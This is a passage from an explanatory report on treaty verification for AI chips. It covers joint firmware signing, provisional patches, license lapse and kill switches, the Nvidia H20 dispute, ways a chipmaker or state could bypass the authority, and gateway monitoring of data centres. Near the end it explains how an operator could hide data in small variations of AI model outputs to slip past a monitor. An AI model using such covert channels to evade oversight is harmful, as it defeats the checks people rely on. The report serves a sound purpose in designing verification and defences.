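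### Standing reviewers with access to the source code

The authority can shorten its review by having a permanent team read the firmware's source code as the chipmaker's engineers write it. The team might work in a secure room at the chipmaker's offices. When an emergency patch arrives, the team will already know the code and have to examine only the changes.

A dishonest chipmaker could still plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a counter that resets to zero under a rare kind of workload. Aarne and Petrie warn that reviewers may not be able to spot subtle backdoors in a finished design, and cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose making designers justify each choice. Reviewers can enforce this more easily for a patch than for a whole chip, because they can insist that an urgent patch contain only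 the repair and ask for a reason for every changed line.

Petrie and Aarne add that auditors may find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor. If a loophole gets through, the damage lasts until someone finds the loophole and the parties release another patch. The team should therefore keep studying urgent patches after signing them.

If the authority had no access to the code, its signature would mean very little. Red Hat is in a similar position when it distributes files from companies such as AMD to its Linux customers. Its *CVE-2024-56161* says it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over what is in them.

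### Reproducible builds

The two parties sign a binary, the file of ones and zeros that the chip runs. A program called a compiler translates source code into this binary. A dishonest chipmaker could show the reviewers clean source code and send the authority a binary made from different code.

A reproducible build prevents this. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same binary, down to the last bit. The authority compiles the source that its reviewers have read and signs only if

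H(binary built by the authority) = H(binary sent by the chipmaker)

The comparison leaves out the signatures, which the parties add later. Comparing takes little time once the system works, but getting it to work can take months. Many compilers insert the date, a folder name or other details that differ between computers, and engineers have to remove them all. The chipmaker should do this work before the treaty takes effect, because nobody will have time for it during an emergency.

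A match proves only that the binary came from that source and those tools. If the chipmaker supplies a corrupt compiler that adds a loophole, both parties will produce the same bad binary. The authority can reduce this risk by examining the compiler's source code and building the compiler with another supplier's tools. Some firmware also includes parts that outside suppliers provide only as binaries. The authority would have to get the source for those parts or isolate them from the code that enforces the treaty.

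Reproducible builds also make it easier to limit an urgent review to three states, because the other members can compile the source after release and confirm that the signed patch matches the source the reviewers read.

### Patches approved in advance

The authority could approve some kinds of patch before anyone needs them. The safest kind turns off a feature without adding code. Suppose attackers find a flaw in the function that lets several customers share one chip. If both parties have already signed a version of the firmware without that function, operators can start installing it the day after the flaw is reported, while engineers work on a proper repair. The last chip would be safe on day 22 instead of day 65.

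The chipmaker cannot add a loophole to firmware that the authority has already examined. It could still release the reduced version without good cause, for instance to hurt customers who depend on the missing function, so operators should be free to decline it. An advance approval must never allow the chipmaker to turn off the rules that enforce the treaty.

A wider class of pre-approved patches might include all repairs to one component, such as the code for the chip's network links. The authority's server would confirm that a patch changes only that component, then sign automatically. This leaves more room for abuse, because a chipmaker could write network code that changes the count of operations in memory. The chip's hardware should therefore block that component from accessing the memory used for the treaty rules. Reviewers should also read each patch within a few weeks, and the authority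 should cancel the advance approval if they find a violation.

### A chipmaker signature that expires

With a provisional signature, the chipmaker signs an urgent patch alone and chips run it for a limited time. If the authority countersigns within that time, the patch becomes permanent. Otherwise, the chips return to the last version that both parties signed. The authority can take its full 14 days while operators install the patch, so the last chip is safe on day 51, the same day as with one signer.

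During the provisional period, a dishonest chipmaker could run firmware that enforces none of the treaty's rules. In 14 days at their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the 10^26 limit in the earlier treaty example. To keep such a fleet below that limit, the authority would have to hold the provisional period to less than six days or slow the chips to about 40% of normal speed.

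A provisional patch cannot be relied on to enforce its own expiry, because a malicious one would ignore it. The boot ROM could enforce the expiry instead, by allowing each patch only five starts. At each start, it would burn a fuse and set a hardware timer to reset the chip after a day. Daily restarts are inconvenient but tolerable in an emergency. A chip with 100 spare fuse bits could support 20 provisional patches.

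The boot ROM should allow another five starts only after the chip has run a new version with both signatures. Otherwise, the chipmaker could sign one provisional patch after another and become the sole signer again for 100 days. The boot ROM also has to block access to the fuses and the chip's permanent keys before it starts the patch, or a bad patch could do damage that outlasts the five days.

Even if the chipmaker is honest, five days is too short for a new team of reviewers, who would need 14. The method therefore works best with standing reviewers who can finish in two days. If they refuse to sign, the chips go back to firmware with a flaw that attackers may understand by then, so the authority would be under heavy pressure to approve a patch it had doubts about.

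### Approval unless the authority objects

The authority could also agree to countersign every urgent patch after, say, 72 hours unless a reviewer objects. The authority's server should run the timer and add the signature automatically. If the chip ran the timer instead, and accepted the chipmaker's signature alone after 72 hours without an objection, the chip's operator could block an objection from reaching it.

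A dishonest chipmaker could send 40 patches just before a holiday and hide a loophole in one of them. The other 39 might be genuine fixes. The Straits Times, citing the security company Qualys, reported that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. The authority could limit the number and length of patches in each 72-hour period and start the timer only after it has received the source code and reproduced the binary.

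These limits make abuse harder, but an automatic countersignature is as permanent as one that follows a careful review. If the chipmaker refuses to raise the minimum version, the authority can get rid of a bad patch only by requiring newer firmware in its licenses. A provisional signature is safer because the patch expires if nobody acts, rather than becoming permanent.

Provisional signatures suit flaws that outsiders are already using against operators, who will want the patch immediately. They are less useful when a loophole benefits the operators themselves. Releasing a patch for such a loophole reveals it to every operator, and those who want to use it will delay installing the patch. The authority should finish its review in secret, then require the new version in every license it issues from the day of release.

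## Who can lock, disable or restore a chip

A chip that needs regular approval to keep working will stop when the approval runs out. Critics call any such design a kill switch, but the term covers three different powers. A signer can let the approval lapse by not renewing it, revoke it early by sending the chip a signed order to stop, or permanently disable ("brick") the chip.

### Lapse, revocation and bricking

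Letting a license lapse is the only method that works on a chip the signer cannot find or contact. Petrie based his off-switch on it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. But an operator with one 6.4-day license in use and two in reserve could keep running the chip for about 19 days after the authority stopped issuing licenses.

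A revocation order works immediately if it arrives, but an operator who expects one can block it. The authority could require each chip to confirm every hour that its license is still valid, and to shut down if it gets no answer. But that would amount to a one-hour license, and a broken cable could stop a whole data center.

A signer could brick a chip, meaning disable it permanently, by burning the wrong fuses or by raising the minimum firmware version above every version that exists. The one advantage of bricking over locking is that someone who later steals the license key cannot revive the chip. This hardly justifies the risk of bricking 10,000 chips by mistake.

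The table shows who holds these powers if the hardware puts no limits on what each key can command.

| Arrangement | Lapse | Early revocation | Bricking | Restoring a locked chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses checked by firmware | Authority | Authority, if the firmware accepts stop orders | Chipmaker, with firmware that burns fuses | Authority with a license, or chipmaker with firmware that skips the check |
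| Joint signing | Nobody, unless the firmware expires, in which case either party can refuse to renew it | Both together | Both together | Both together |
| Guarantee processor | Authority, if the processor needs licenses or its firmware expires | Authority, if the processor accepts stop orders | Authority through the processor's firmware, chipmaker through the main chip's | Authority |
| Key wired into many circuits | Authority | Nobody | Chipmaker, with firmware that burns fuses | Authority |

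The operator can always switch off its own chips or refuse a license, but it cannot restore a locked chip under any of the arrangements. It can also decline new firmware, so a chipmaker could brick chips with an update only by tricking operators into installing it.

Aarne and Petrie describe region locking, in which a device locks unless it can verify that it is close to an authorized landmark server. Whoever runs these servers could also lock chips by deciding where they may run, but could not single out one device.

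### Firmware that expires

A chip can also lock because its firmware has expired. In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, each update comes with a set lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the device tracks. When the time runs out, the device locks or drops to baseline mode until the operator installs newer firmware. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that fixes for their bugs reach every device quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI was developing so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

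In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, new firmware needs the signatures of all the approvers, which are major states or groups of states, so any one of them could lock every device by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be especially dangerous if an approver had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and leave only its rivals' chips locked.

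They would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version. If there are n approvers and an extension needs e signatures, any e of them can keep the old firmware in use, and any n − e + 1 can lock the devices by refusing. With five approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who can keep old firmware in use | Approvers who can lock every device |
|---|---|---|
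| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so making it harder to lock the devices also makes it easier to keep flawed firmware in use. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise. With only three approvers, a majority rule would let two of them threaten the third with a lock. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, for instance to make a leading state share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

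On a chip with joint signing, the parties could make extensions valid without the chipmaker's signature. An extension contains no new code, so the chipmaker's engineers have nothing to check. Neither the chipmaker nor its government could then lock the chips by refusing to sign.

### A deadlock, day by day

Suppose all five approvers must sign new firmware and any three can extend the current version. On day 0, the chips install version 12, which expires on day 90.

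On day 60, the chipmaker submits version 13, which halves the limit on unlicensed training runs. Four approvers sign it by day 70. The fifth refuses unless the others give it access to their most advanced models. By day 80 the talks have stalled, and operators are postponing long training runs because they don't know whether their chips will work in two weeks.

On day 85, three approvers sign a 30-day extension of version 12. Almost every chip receives it by day 90 and keeps running. The chips in one isolated data center lock because the courier carrying the extension is late. The courier arrives on day 91, and the chips start again after losing a day's work.

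If extensions also needed all five signatures, every chip would lock on day 90. If the other four approvers gave in on day 97 and the fifth then signed version 13, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have lost 16.8 million chip-hours, and every approver would have learned that refusing to sign wins concessions.

With the extension, the fifth approver blocks the new limit but cannot stop anyone's chips. Repeated extensions could keep the old limit in force for years. If version 12 had a serious security flaw, each extension would also prolong the flaw, which would give the fifth approver back some leverage.

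Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately letting any major party stop the chips by refusing consent, so that AI development could continue only if all of them agreed. They think this would be more feasible if it applied to chips used for AI research, while chips running finished systems, especially critical ones, could fall back on a baseline that did not allow research. A hospital's software, for example, would then keep working during a deadlock.

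### Secret extensions

Approvers could also abuse the power to extend. After all five sign version 13, three of them could secretly extend version 12 for their own data centers. The chips there would keep following the old rules and could not detect that version 13 exists. Chips that have installed version 13 cannot return to version 12, so the three states would have to keep some chips on version 12 from the start and explain why those chips send no reports.

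Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that would each hold one approver's private key and number every approval they sign. Suppose a state's device signs approval 57, under which version 13 replaces version 12 on day 90. If an official then asks the device to extend version 12 past day 90, the device detects the conflict with approval 57 and refuses to sign.

Numbering signatures would help expose a secret extension even if the device did not refuse to sign it. If the secret extension were number 58, the state's next public signature would be number 59, and the other states would ask to see number 58. But the next public signature might be three months away, and by then the secret data centers could have finished a training run.

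Backups look like the hardest part of this scheme. An approver needs a backup of its key in case the signing device fails. A second device restored from an old backup would have no record of number 57 and would sign the conflicting extension. A safer backup would be a different key that chips accept only after the approvers publicly agree to switch to it. The approvers would also have to watch each key being created inside its device, because a copy made before the key was in the device could sign anything without a number.

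### When a key or a signer disappears

Petrie points out that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker, a fire or a war destroyed every copy of the license keys. He recommends encrypted backups in several parts of the world, secure hardware for storing the keys and strict control over who can enter the sites.

Splitting the key among several states also helps, but requiring more shares for a signature makes the key easier to lose as well as harder to steal. If any seven of ten shares can produce a signature, a thief needs seven, and the key is lost once four have been destroyed. If each share had a 5% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of losing the key would be about 0.1%, compared with about 40% if signing took all ten shares. A war could destroy several shares at once, so the states should keep them far apart.

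If the backups fail too, the outcome depends on the signing arrangement. If firmware checks the licenses, the chipmaker can put a new authority key in the next update. Under joint signing, the chips keep running approved firmware until it expires, but they can never accept another version. If the key is wired into the circuits, the chips stop working permanently.

A recovery key could prevent this. The factory would build the key's public half into the chip, and the key could be used only to install a new authority key. Anyone who stole it could take over the authority's role, so using it should require approval from more states than an ordinary signature does. Baseline mode would keep the chips partly useful while their owners bought new chips, but it would not replace the lost key.

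The treaty parties might also dissolve the authority. Its keys would still exist, but nobody would have the right to use them, so backups would not help. If the chips then locked, any state able to dissolve the authority could threaten everyone else's computing, and if they unlocked, states that disliked the limits would have a reason to dissolve it. Baseline mode would weaken both the threat and the incentive. The treaty could also name a successor and let a large majority of members use the recovery key to install the successor's key.

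If the chipmaker went bankrupt, jointly signed chips would get no more security patches. The authority could keep the current version from expiring if extensions did not need the chipmaker's signature. The chipmaker's private key would be among the assets for sale, possibly to a company that some treaty parties distrust. The chipmaker could deposit its source code and a recovery key with a third party in advance. It should not deposit the key with the authority, which would then control both signatures.

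The chipmaker's government might instead forbid it to serve one country. The ban would affect repairs more than firmware, because an ordinary signed image works on every chip of the same model and anyone could copy it into that country. It would also affect licenses more than firmware if the chipmaker's servers delivered them. The government could also order the chipmaker to write firmware that refuses to run in that country, but the authority could decline to sign it. That power to refuse is probably the best reason for a country worried about sanctions to want a second signer. Recovery keys would help little, since the government could forbid their use as well.

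### The H20 dispute and the Clipper chip

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sells in China. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The US government had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier.

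Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports that China's cyberspace regulator cited US experts as saying that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. Even if true, this would not show that the H20 contained the technology. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator demanded explanations and supporting evidence from Nvidia. The company replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. This is hard to prove because it requires showing that something is absent from the chip.

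Within about a week, Nvidia had published a broader argument against kill switches, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Export Compliance Daily covered it on August 7 in *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia lists uses of its processors where a shutdown could be dangerous, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw.

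The statement's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to decrypt them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of this access undermined users' confidence. The government eventually abandoned the program.

The US government planned to split each Clipper chip's decryption key between two of its own agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department, which did little to reassure critics. A license key is less intrusive, because it can be used to stop a chip but not to read the owner's data. Even so, an international body sharing control of license keys would have to be much more independent of the chipmaker's government than those agencies were.

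### The reply from supporters of chip security rules

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the act does not require a kill switch. It quotes a clause saying nothing in the bill requires mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. Location checks could come in a software update, would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and could not read its data or stop it from working. The group also contrasts the Clipper program's secret algorithms with a transparent process run by the companies.

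Critics have focused on what might come later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the Commerce Department would have to study further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch or a way to slow chips down. This does not contradict the clause, since the government can study a mechanism without requiring it.

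The Action Fund's reply works for location checks but not for most designs with a second signer. An expired license from the authority hinders a chip's functionality, and joint signing needs new hardware. Supporters of these designs can still promise transparency, but they also have to argue that the power to stop chips is worth having.

Supporters of chip licensing cite smuggling as one argument for it. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believed smuggling was taking place. A location check can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but it doesn't stop the smuggler from using the chip. If the chip needed a license, the authority could stop renewing the license.

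Nvidia has also made Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software, compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Monitoring alone does not let Nvidia disable a chip.

### What a second signer changes

Requiring a second signature answers the part of Nvidia's objection about abuse by one party. In the parking-brake comparison, the dealer alone controls the brake. If a chip accepts new firmware and stop orders only with both signatures, neither the chipmaker nor the authority can use them to stop a customer's chips without the other's agreement.

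If a chip needs a license from each of several parties, any one of them can lock it by withholding its license. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a license from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of those states withheld their licenses. If China were one of them, the United States could not shut down chips in China by withholding licenses, but China could also keep licensing an operator that was breaking the treaty. Requiring licenses from any two of five states would be a compromise.

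A second signer leaves the danger of a new point of failure in place and in some ways adds to it, because the authority's key, its servers and the code that checks its signatures are all new targets. If chips stop only when their licenses lapse, hackers who stole the license key could unlock chips but not stop them. To stop them, the hackers would have to destroy every copy of the key or keep licenses from arriving. To guard against network failure, Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. His off-switch also puts thousands of independent checks on each chip, which fits Nvidia's principle of layered safeguards, but these checks could all depend on the same private key.

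Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialized AI chips and leave out personal devices. This would probably exempt the game consoles on Nvidia's list, but not a data center that analyzes a hospital's scans. If the data center stopped receiving licenses, the hospital would have to rely on baseline mode.

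## Whether the chipmaker alone could bypass the authority

If a chip checks licenses in firmware that only the chipmaker signs, the chipmaker can remove the authority's control with a single update. Under the other three arrangements, an update alone should not be enough. But the chipmaker also designs the chip, controls its test modes and orders its production, and it could use any of these powers to bypass the authority.

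The chipmaker would usually need a partner, because an operator has to install the altered firmware or run the altered chips. The most likely partner is a state that wants to escape a limit it has agreed to, or a company working for such a state.

### The four signing arrangements

If firmware checks the licenses, the chipmaker could bypass the authority alone just by releasing a version with a different authority key or no license check. An operator trying to escape the limits would not pass on an attestation that exposed the change. The authority might notice only that some chips had stopped requesting licenses, which would also happen if the operator had switched them off.

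Someone could bypass the authority without involving the chipmaker's managers. Petrie points out that they could steal the company's signing key, or get an employee to add a backdoor or create a modified version of the firmware. The authority therefore has to trust everyone who can use that key or change the code before it is signed.

Joint signing stops the chipmaker from updating the chip's code alone, because the authority's key, A, is built into the silicon and the chip rejects any new version that the authority has not signed. The chipmaker could still hide a loophole in code that the authority's reviewers approve. It would also keep its powers over any part of the chip that the signature check does not cover.

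With a guarantee processor, the chipmaker can still rewrite the main chip's firmware, but it cannot rewrite the rules. New firmware would help the chipmaker bypass them only if the processor relied on the main chip's reports, or if data could travel over a link that avoids the processor, such as the direct links between chips in a rack.

If the key is wired into the chip's circuits, no firmware can replace it or skip the license check. The chipmaker would have to build any bypass into the design before making the chips.

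| Arrangement | Can an update bypass the authority? | What the authority must trust the chipmaker for |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses checked by firmware | Yes | Every release, and the safety of its signing key |
| Joint signing | Only if reviewers miss a loophole | The chip's design, its debug modes and a full list of its programmable parts |
| Guarantee processor | Only if the processor relies on the main chip's reports or some data avoids it | A design in which all relevant data passes through the processor |
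| Key wired into many circuits | No | A design in which the circuits control every essential operation |

### Debug and factory modes

Whoever controls a chip's debug modes may be able to run code that nobody has signed.

When a chip with Caliptra enters debug mode, the hardware erases the chip's secrets before it opens the debug port, and the number from which the chip derives its keys changes to a publicly known value. The chip's certificate also shows that debugging is on. Only a cold boot can return the chip to normal. These measures protect data and prevent a chip in debug mode from passing as a normal one or using its normal keys, but the chip may still be able to do unlicensed work.

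Caliptra also relies on a signal from the rest of the chip to detect when debugging is on. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to enter an insecure state whenever the rest of the chip is in a debug state, but the chipmaker builds the circuit that sends the signal. If that circuit opened the rest of the chip to debugging while signaling that it was locked, the attestation would look normal. Requiring both parties' signatures to open debug access would help only if auditors had checked this circuit.

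When a chip comes off the production line, its fuses are still blank, so Caliptra's boot ROM does not check the chipmaker's key against them. It also skips the check for old firmware. Factories need this mode for testing, but a chip that left the factory still in this mode would accept firmware signed with anyone's keys.

Inspectors at final test can confirm that each chip has moved to its production state. They also have to account for chips that never reach them, including those the factory reports as defective. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The authority would then depend on an accurate count of the chips on each wafer.

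### Parts of the chip with separate firmware or none

The authority's signature protects only the code that the hardware will not run without that signature. Some code has to run earlier, such as the code that sets up the chip's clocks. Caliptra can record up to eight measurements of code and settings that the chip loads before Caliptra's own firmware starts. If there are more than eight, the chip must turn off attestation until its next cold reset. The recorded measurements let an outsider detect a change in the early code, but they do not let the authority block it.

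Other parts check their own firmware and may do it badly, as the AMD microcode flaw shows. According to Google, as quoted in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025), the flaw arose because AMD used an example key from a US government standards document in an early chip, then kept using it through at least the Zen 4 generation. A second signature on the rest of the firmware would not have fixed this.

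The chipmaker should therefore give the authority a list of every programmable part. For each part, either the authority should sign the firmware or the chipmaker should show that the part cannot affect metering, licenses or rules. Many AI chips consist of several smaller chips in one package, and CHIPS Alliance expects some of these packages to have a single security controller that serves all the chips. In those cases, the authority would also have to check the connections between the chips. None of these safeguards would cover a part missing from the list, and only a review of the whole design could find it.

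### Control of the design files

A flaw that the chipmaker hides in the design will appear in every chip, even if the factory is honest. Ansari considers such supply-chain attacks a more serious threat from states than tampering with finished chips. Even a very capable state could not economically open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, but a single backdoor added during design, manufacturing or packaging can affect a whole production run.

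The main defenses are design review, production oversight and imaging of sample chips. Petrie would use reviewers with no ties to the chipmaker, because the company wants to keep costs down and avoid disrupting its customers. Aarne and Petrie write that commercial designers usually cut security testing to get chips out quickly, and that the security features in their chips may be hard to separate from the rest of a proprietary product. They think a slower, open process with expert review would probably produce more secure chips.

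Verifying a chip's design and manufacture may not be enough to rule out a bypass by the chipmaker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of verification techniques, which concluded that no single one gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch these hardware flaws once the chips are in use. Combining several techniques would give more assurance, but the authority would still have to trust the design team to some degree. A small guarantee processor with a published design would reduce the trust required.

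### Chips without the authority's key

The chipmaker could also make chips that don't contain A, and no signing rule would affect them. Aarne and Petrie note that nothing in their system would physically stop a country with its own chip industry from doing this.

Monitoring production is the obvious response and looks feasible for now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A chipmaker without its own factory would need help from several of these companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

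Chips that already exist are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

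Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. An operator with a data center just below that size could break the example treaty's limit of 10^26 operations in about 58 days if the chips ran at their peak 8-bit speed, though real training would take longer.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based partly on chipmakers' records, and a recall of some chips to add the new controls. A dishonest chipmaker could leave chips out of its records, so the authority should compare those records with the foundry's production figures and the buyers' accounts.

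### An order from the chipmaker's government

An honest chipmaker may still have to obey its government. Under joint signing, a government that ordered the company to sign altered firmware would also need the authority's signature. This also protects the company, because it can truthfully say that its own signature is not enough.

The chipmaker's government could order the company to hand over its debug credentials, hide a function in the next design or divert chips to a secret site. It could also forbid the company to tell anyone. Aarne and Petrie cite governments' influence over their companies as one reason nobody could conclusively prove that a government has no secret data centers.

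The chipmaker's home government might also have power over the authority. If the authority's signing devices, staff and reviewers were all in that country, the government could order both signatures. The authority should therefore spread its key shares across several states. If any seven of ten shares can produce a signature, the home government and its close allies should hold no more than six. They could still block updates if they held at least four.

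Splitting signing authority protects only the keys. A government that can order a hidden change to the chip's design does not need either signature, so foreign reviewers must have access to the design before production starts.

### How long a stolen key stays dangerous

Chipmakers can also lose control of their keys by accident. Intel Boot Guard is a system that checks the first firmware a computer runs, and it relies on a hash that the computer's maker burns into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani, who work at the security company Binarly, describe three leaks of the matching private keys:

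- In 2022, firmware source code and keys from a manufacturer of Lenovo computers appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The keys worked on devices from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.
- In 2023, a ransomware group broke into the computer maker MSI and leaked keys that affected more than 100 MSI devices.
- In 2025, keys turned up inside a firmware update package from Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands. Binarly found 11 affected firmware releases, the newest from February 2025.

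Nobody can change the hash in these devices, so each one stays exposed as long as people use it. A computer bought in 2022 and kept for eight years would be exposed until 2030, even if the leak lasted only a few days.

The MSI leak also included an Intel platform key for unlocking devices, which Matrosov and Pagani describe as more powerful than the Boot Guard keys. They found it on products from HP, Lenovo and three other companies. The authority should therefore worry about unlock keys as much as about firmware keys.

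Carelessness causes problems too. Matrosov and Pagani examined 80,000 firmware images from more than a decade and found that 10% used keys meant only for testing, some with "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The problem involved a different key, which manufacturers can replace with an update. In an October 2025 version of their talk, they reported finding almost no affected firmware that year.

Caliptra improves on Boot Guard by giving the chipmaker spare keys and a way to revoke stolen ones. But a revocation works only on chips that receive the update. If the chipmaker is the only signer, an operator can refuse the update and install firmware that ignores licenses and is signed with a stolen key. Joint signing protects even chips that haven't been updated, because the thief also needs the authority's signature. The two parties should store their keys on different kinds of equipment, or one flaw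 could expose both.

### What the authority could do without the chipmaker

The authority could abuse its own key, and the chipmaker could not block every such abuse. Where the authority issues licenses, it could give a favored operator as many as it wanted while everyone else stayed within the treaty's limits. Requiring several regulators to sign each license would make this harder. Publishing the number of licenses each operator receives would make favoritism easier to spot, though operators might object to revealing how much computing they use. Giving the decision to the chipmaker would create another conflict of interest, because refusing licenses could bring the company bad publicity, as Petrie notes.

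Under joint signing, the authority can refuse an update but cannot make one. It has the most power with a guarantee processor, since it alone signs the firmware that contains the rules. It could remove a rule for one state's chips, or write firmware that copies some of the data passing through the processor. The operator would have to watch for unexplained traffic. Requiring a second signature on the processor's firmware, from the chipmaker or a rival group of states, would stop the authority from making such changes alone, but the second signer could then block repairs to the rules.

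### A public log of everything signed

Both parties could publish the hash of every firmware version, policy and key change they sign. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to detect improperly issued website certificates. Caliptra records the firmware versions a chip has run, but that record covers only one chip since its last cold boot and does not list what the signers have approved.

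A log is cheap to run but records only what the signers enter. A chipmaker that signed a secret version would leave it out. If someone later found that version on a chip, the missing entry would be good evidence of cheating, but an operator cooperating with the chipmaker could keep inspectors away from the chip.

The log would be a much stronger safeguard if chips could start only firmware listed in it. The log's entries would form a tree of hashes, like the one for a fleet's licenses, and independent witnesses would sign the top hash. In a log with a million entries, each firmware image would need to include about 20 hashes, less than a kilobyte, to prove it was listed. The boot ROM would need the witnesses' public keys, so the check would require new chips.

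Such a check would prevent the two parties from secretly approving a special version for one state, which joint signing alone cannot do. It would not stop them from openly signing bad code, and nobody can tell from a hash what the code does. It also would not affect debug modes or hidden circuits.

### Two security processors from rival blocs

If each bloc supplied its own security processor and the device locked whenever their outputs differed, one bloc's backdoor would be useless unless the other bloc's processor had a backdoor that behaved the same way. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not working together.

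Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of an AI chip's cost. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, the extra 5% would pay for another 5,000 chips. They think the design would work best with only two blocs whose members trust one another.

This remedy prevents a bypass through either processor, but both blocs still have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting that part with nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. The processors also cannot control data that does not pass through them, so the main chip's design still matters. Either bloc could lock the devices by making its processor give a different output, so the design protects the rules better than the operator's supply of computing.

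### Monitoring outside the chip

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data center's connections to the outside world instead of relying on its chips. Their gateway device would compute hashes of all data entering or leaving and send only the hashes to the authority, while the operator kept the data. The authority could later require the operator to send the data matching hashes of its choosing to a protected facility, which would rerun the declared work and compare the results.

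The authority could check a random sample of the operator's records, as it could with chips, instead of checking them all. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Each side supplies some of the equipment and checks the other's output through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber, so the two sides do not need a processor they both trust. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

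The gateway would help even if the chipmaker had bypassed every control on the chip, because it does not depend on the chip's firmware or design. It makes the results of secret work hard to send out of the data center, but it does not directly stop the work, so someone could still train a model there in secret.

Some information could also get out unnoticed. AI models can give slightly different answers to the same request, and an operator could hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the worst case is

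0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

At this rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in less than three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable could reduce the leak to almost nothing, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent progress toward repeatability. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 hidden bits a day. The gateway does not limit incoming hidden messages.

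Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. A full system would also need storage for the operator's data, a facility for rerunning the work, and close physical monitoring to rule out other connections. They have not tested the complete design on real equipment. Their software simulation ran at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built hardware that does part of the job at that higher speed. The system works only at data centers the authority knows about.

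### What could be ready for a treaty

Ansari's April 2026 survey found that the hardware mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, on-chip metering and built-in off-switches all still require research and development. States could now use mechanisms such as physical inspections, export controls and monitoring of chip factories.

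The survey gives its lowest rating, "speculative", to a scheme in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what happens when a signer does not respond. The rating does not apply directly to joint signing of firmware, since Caliptra's published code already checks two signatures, but many of the same questions would arise if the signers were states. A working signature check also does not solve the problems of debug modes and hidden circuits.

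Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. This is a realistic standard for the next few years. But Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight existing proposals for AI agreements focused more on controlling known facilities than on tracking new chips or finding hidden facilities. If a chipmaker can supply a hidden data center with chips that lack the authority's key, it doesn't need to defeat the signature check.
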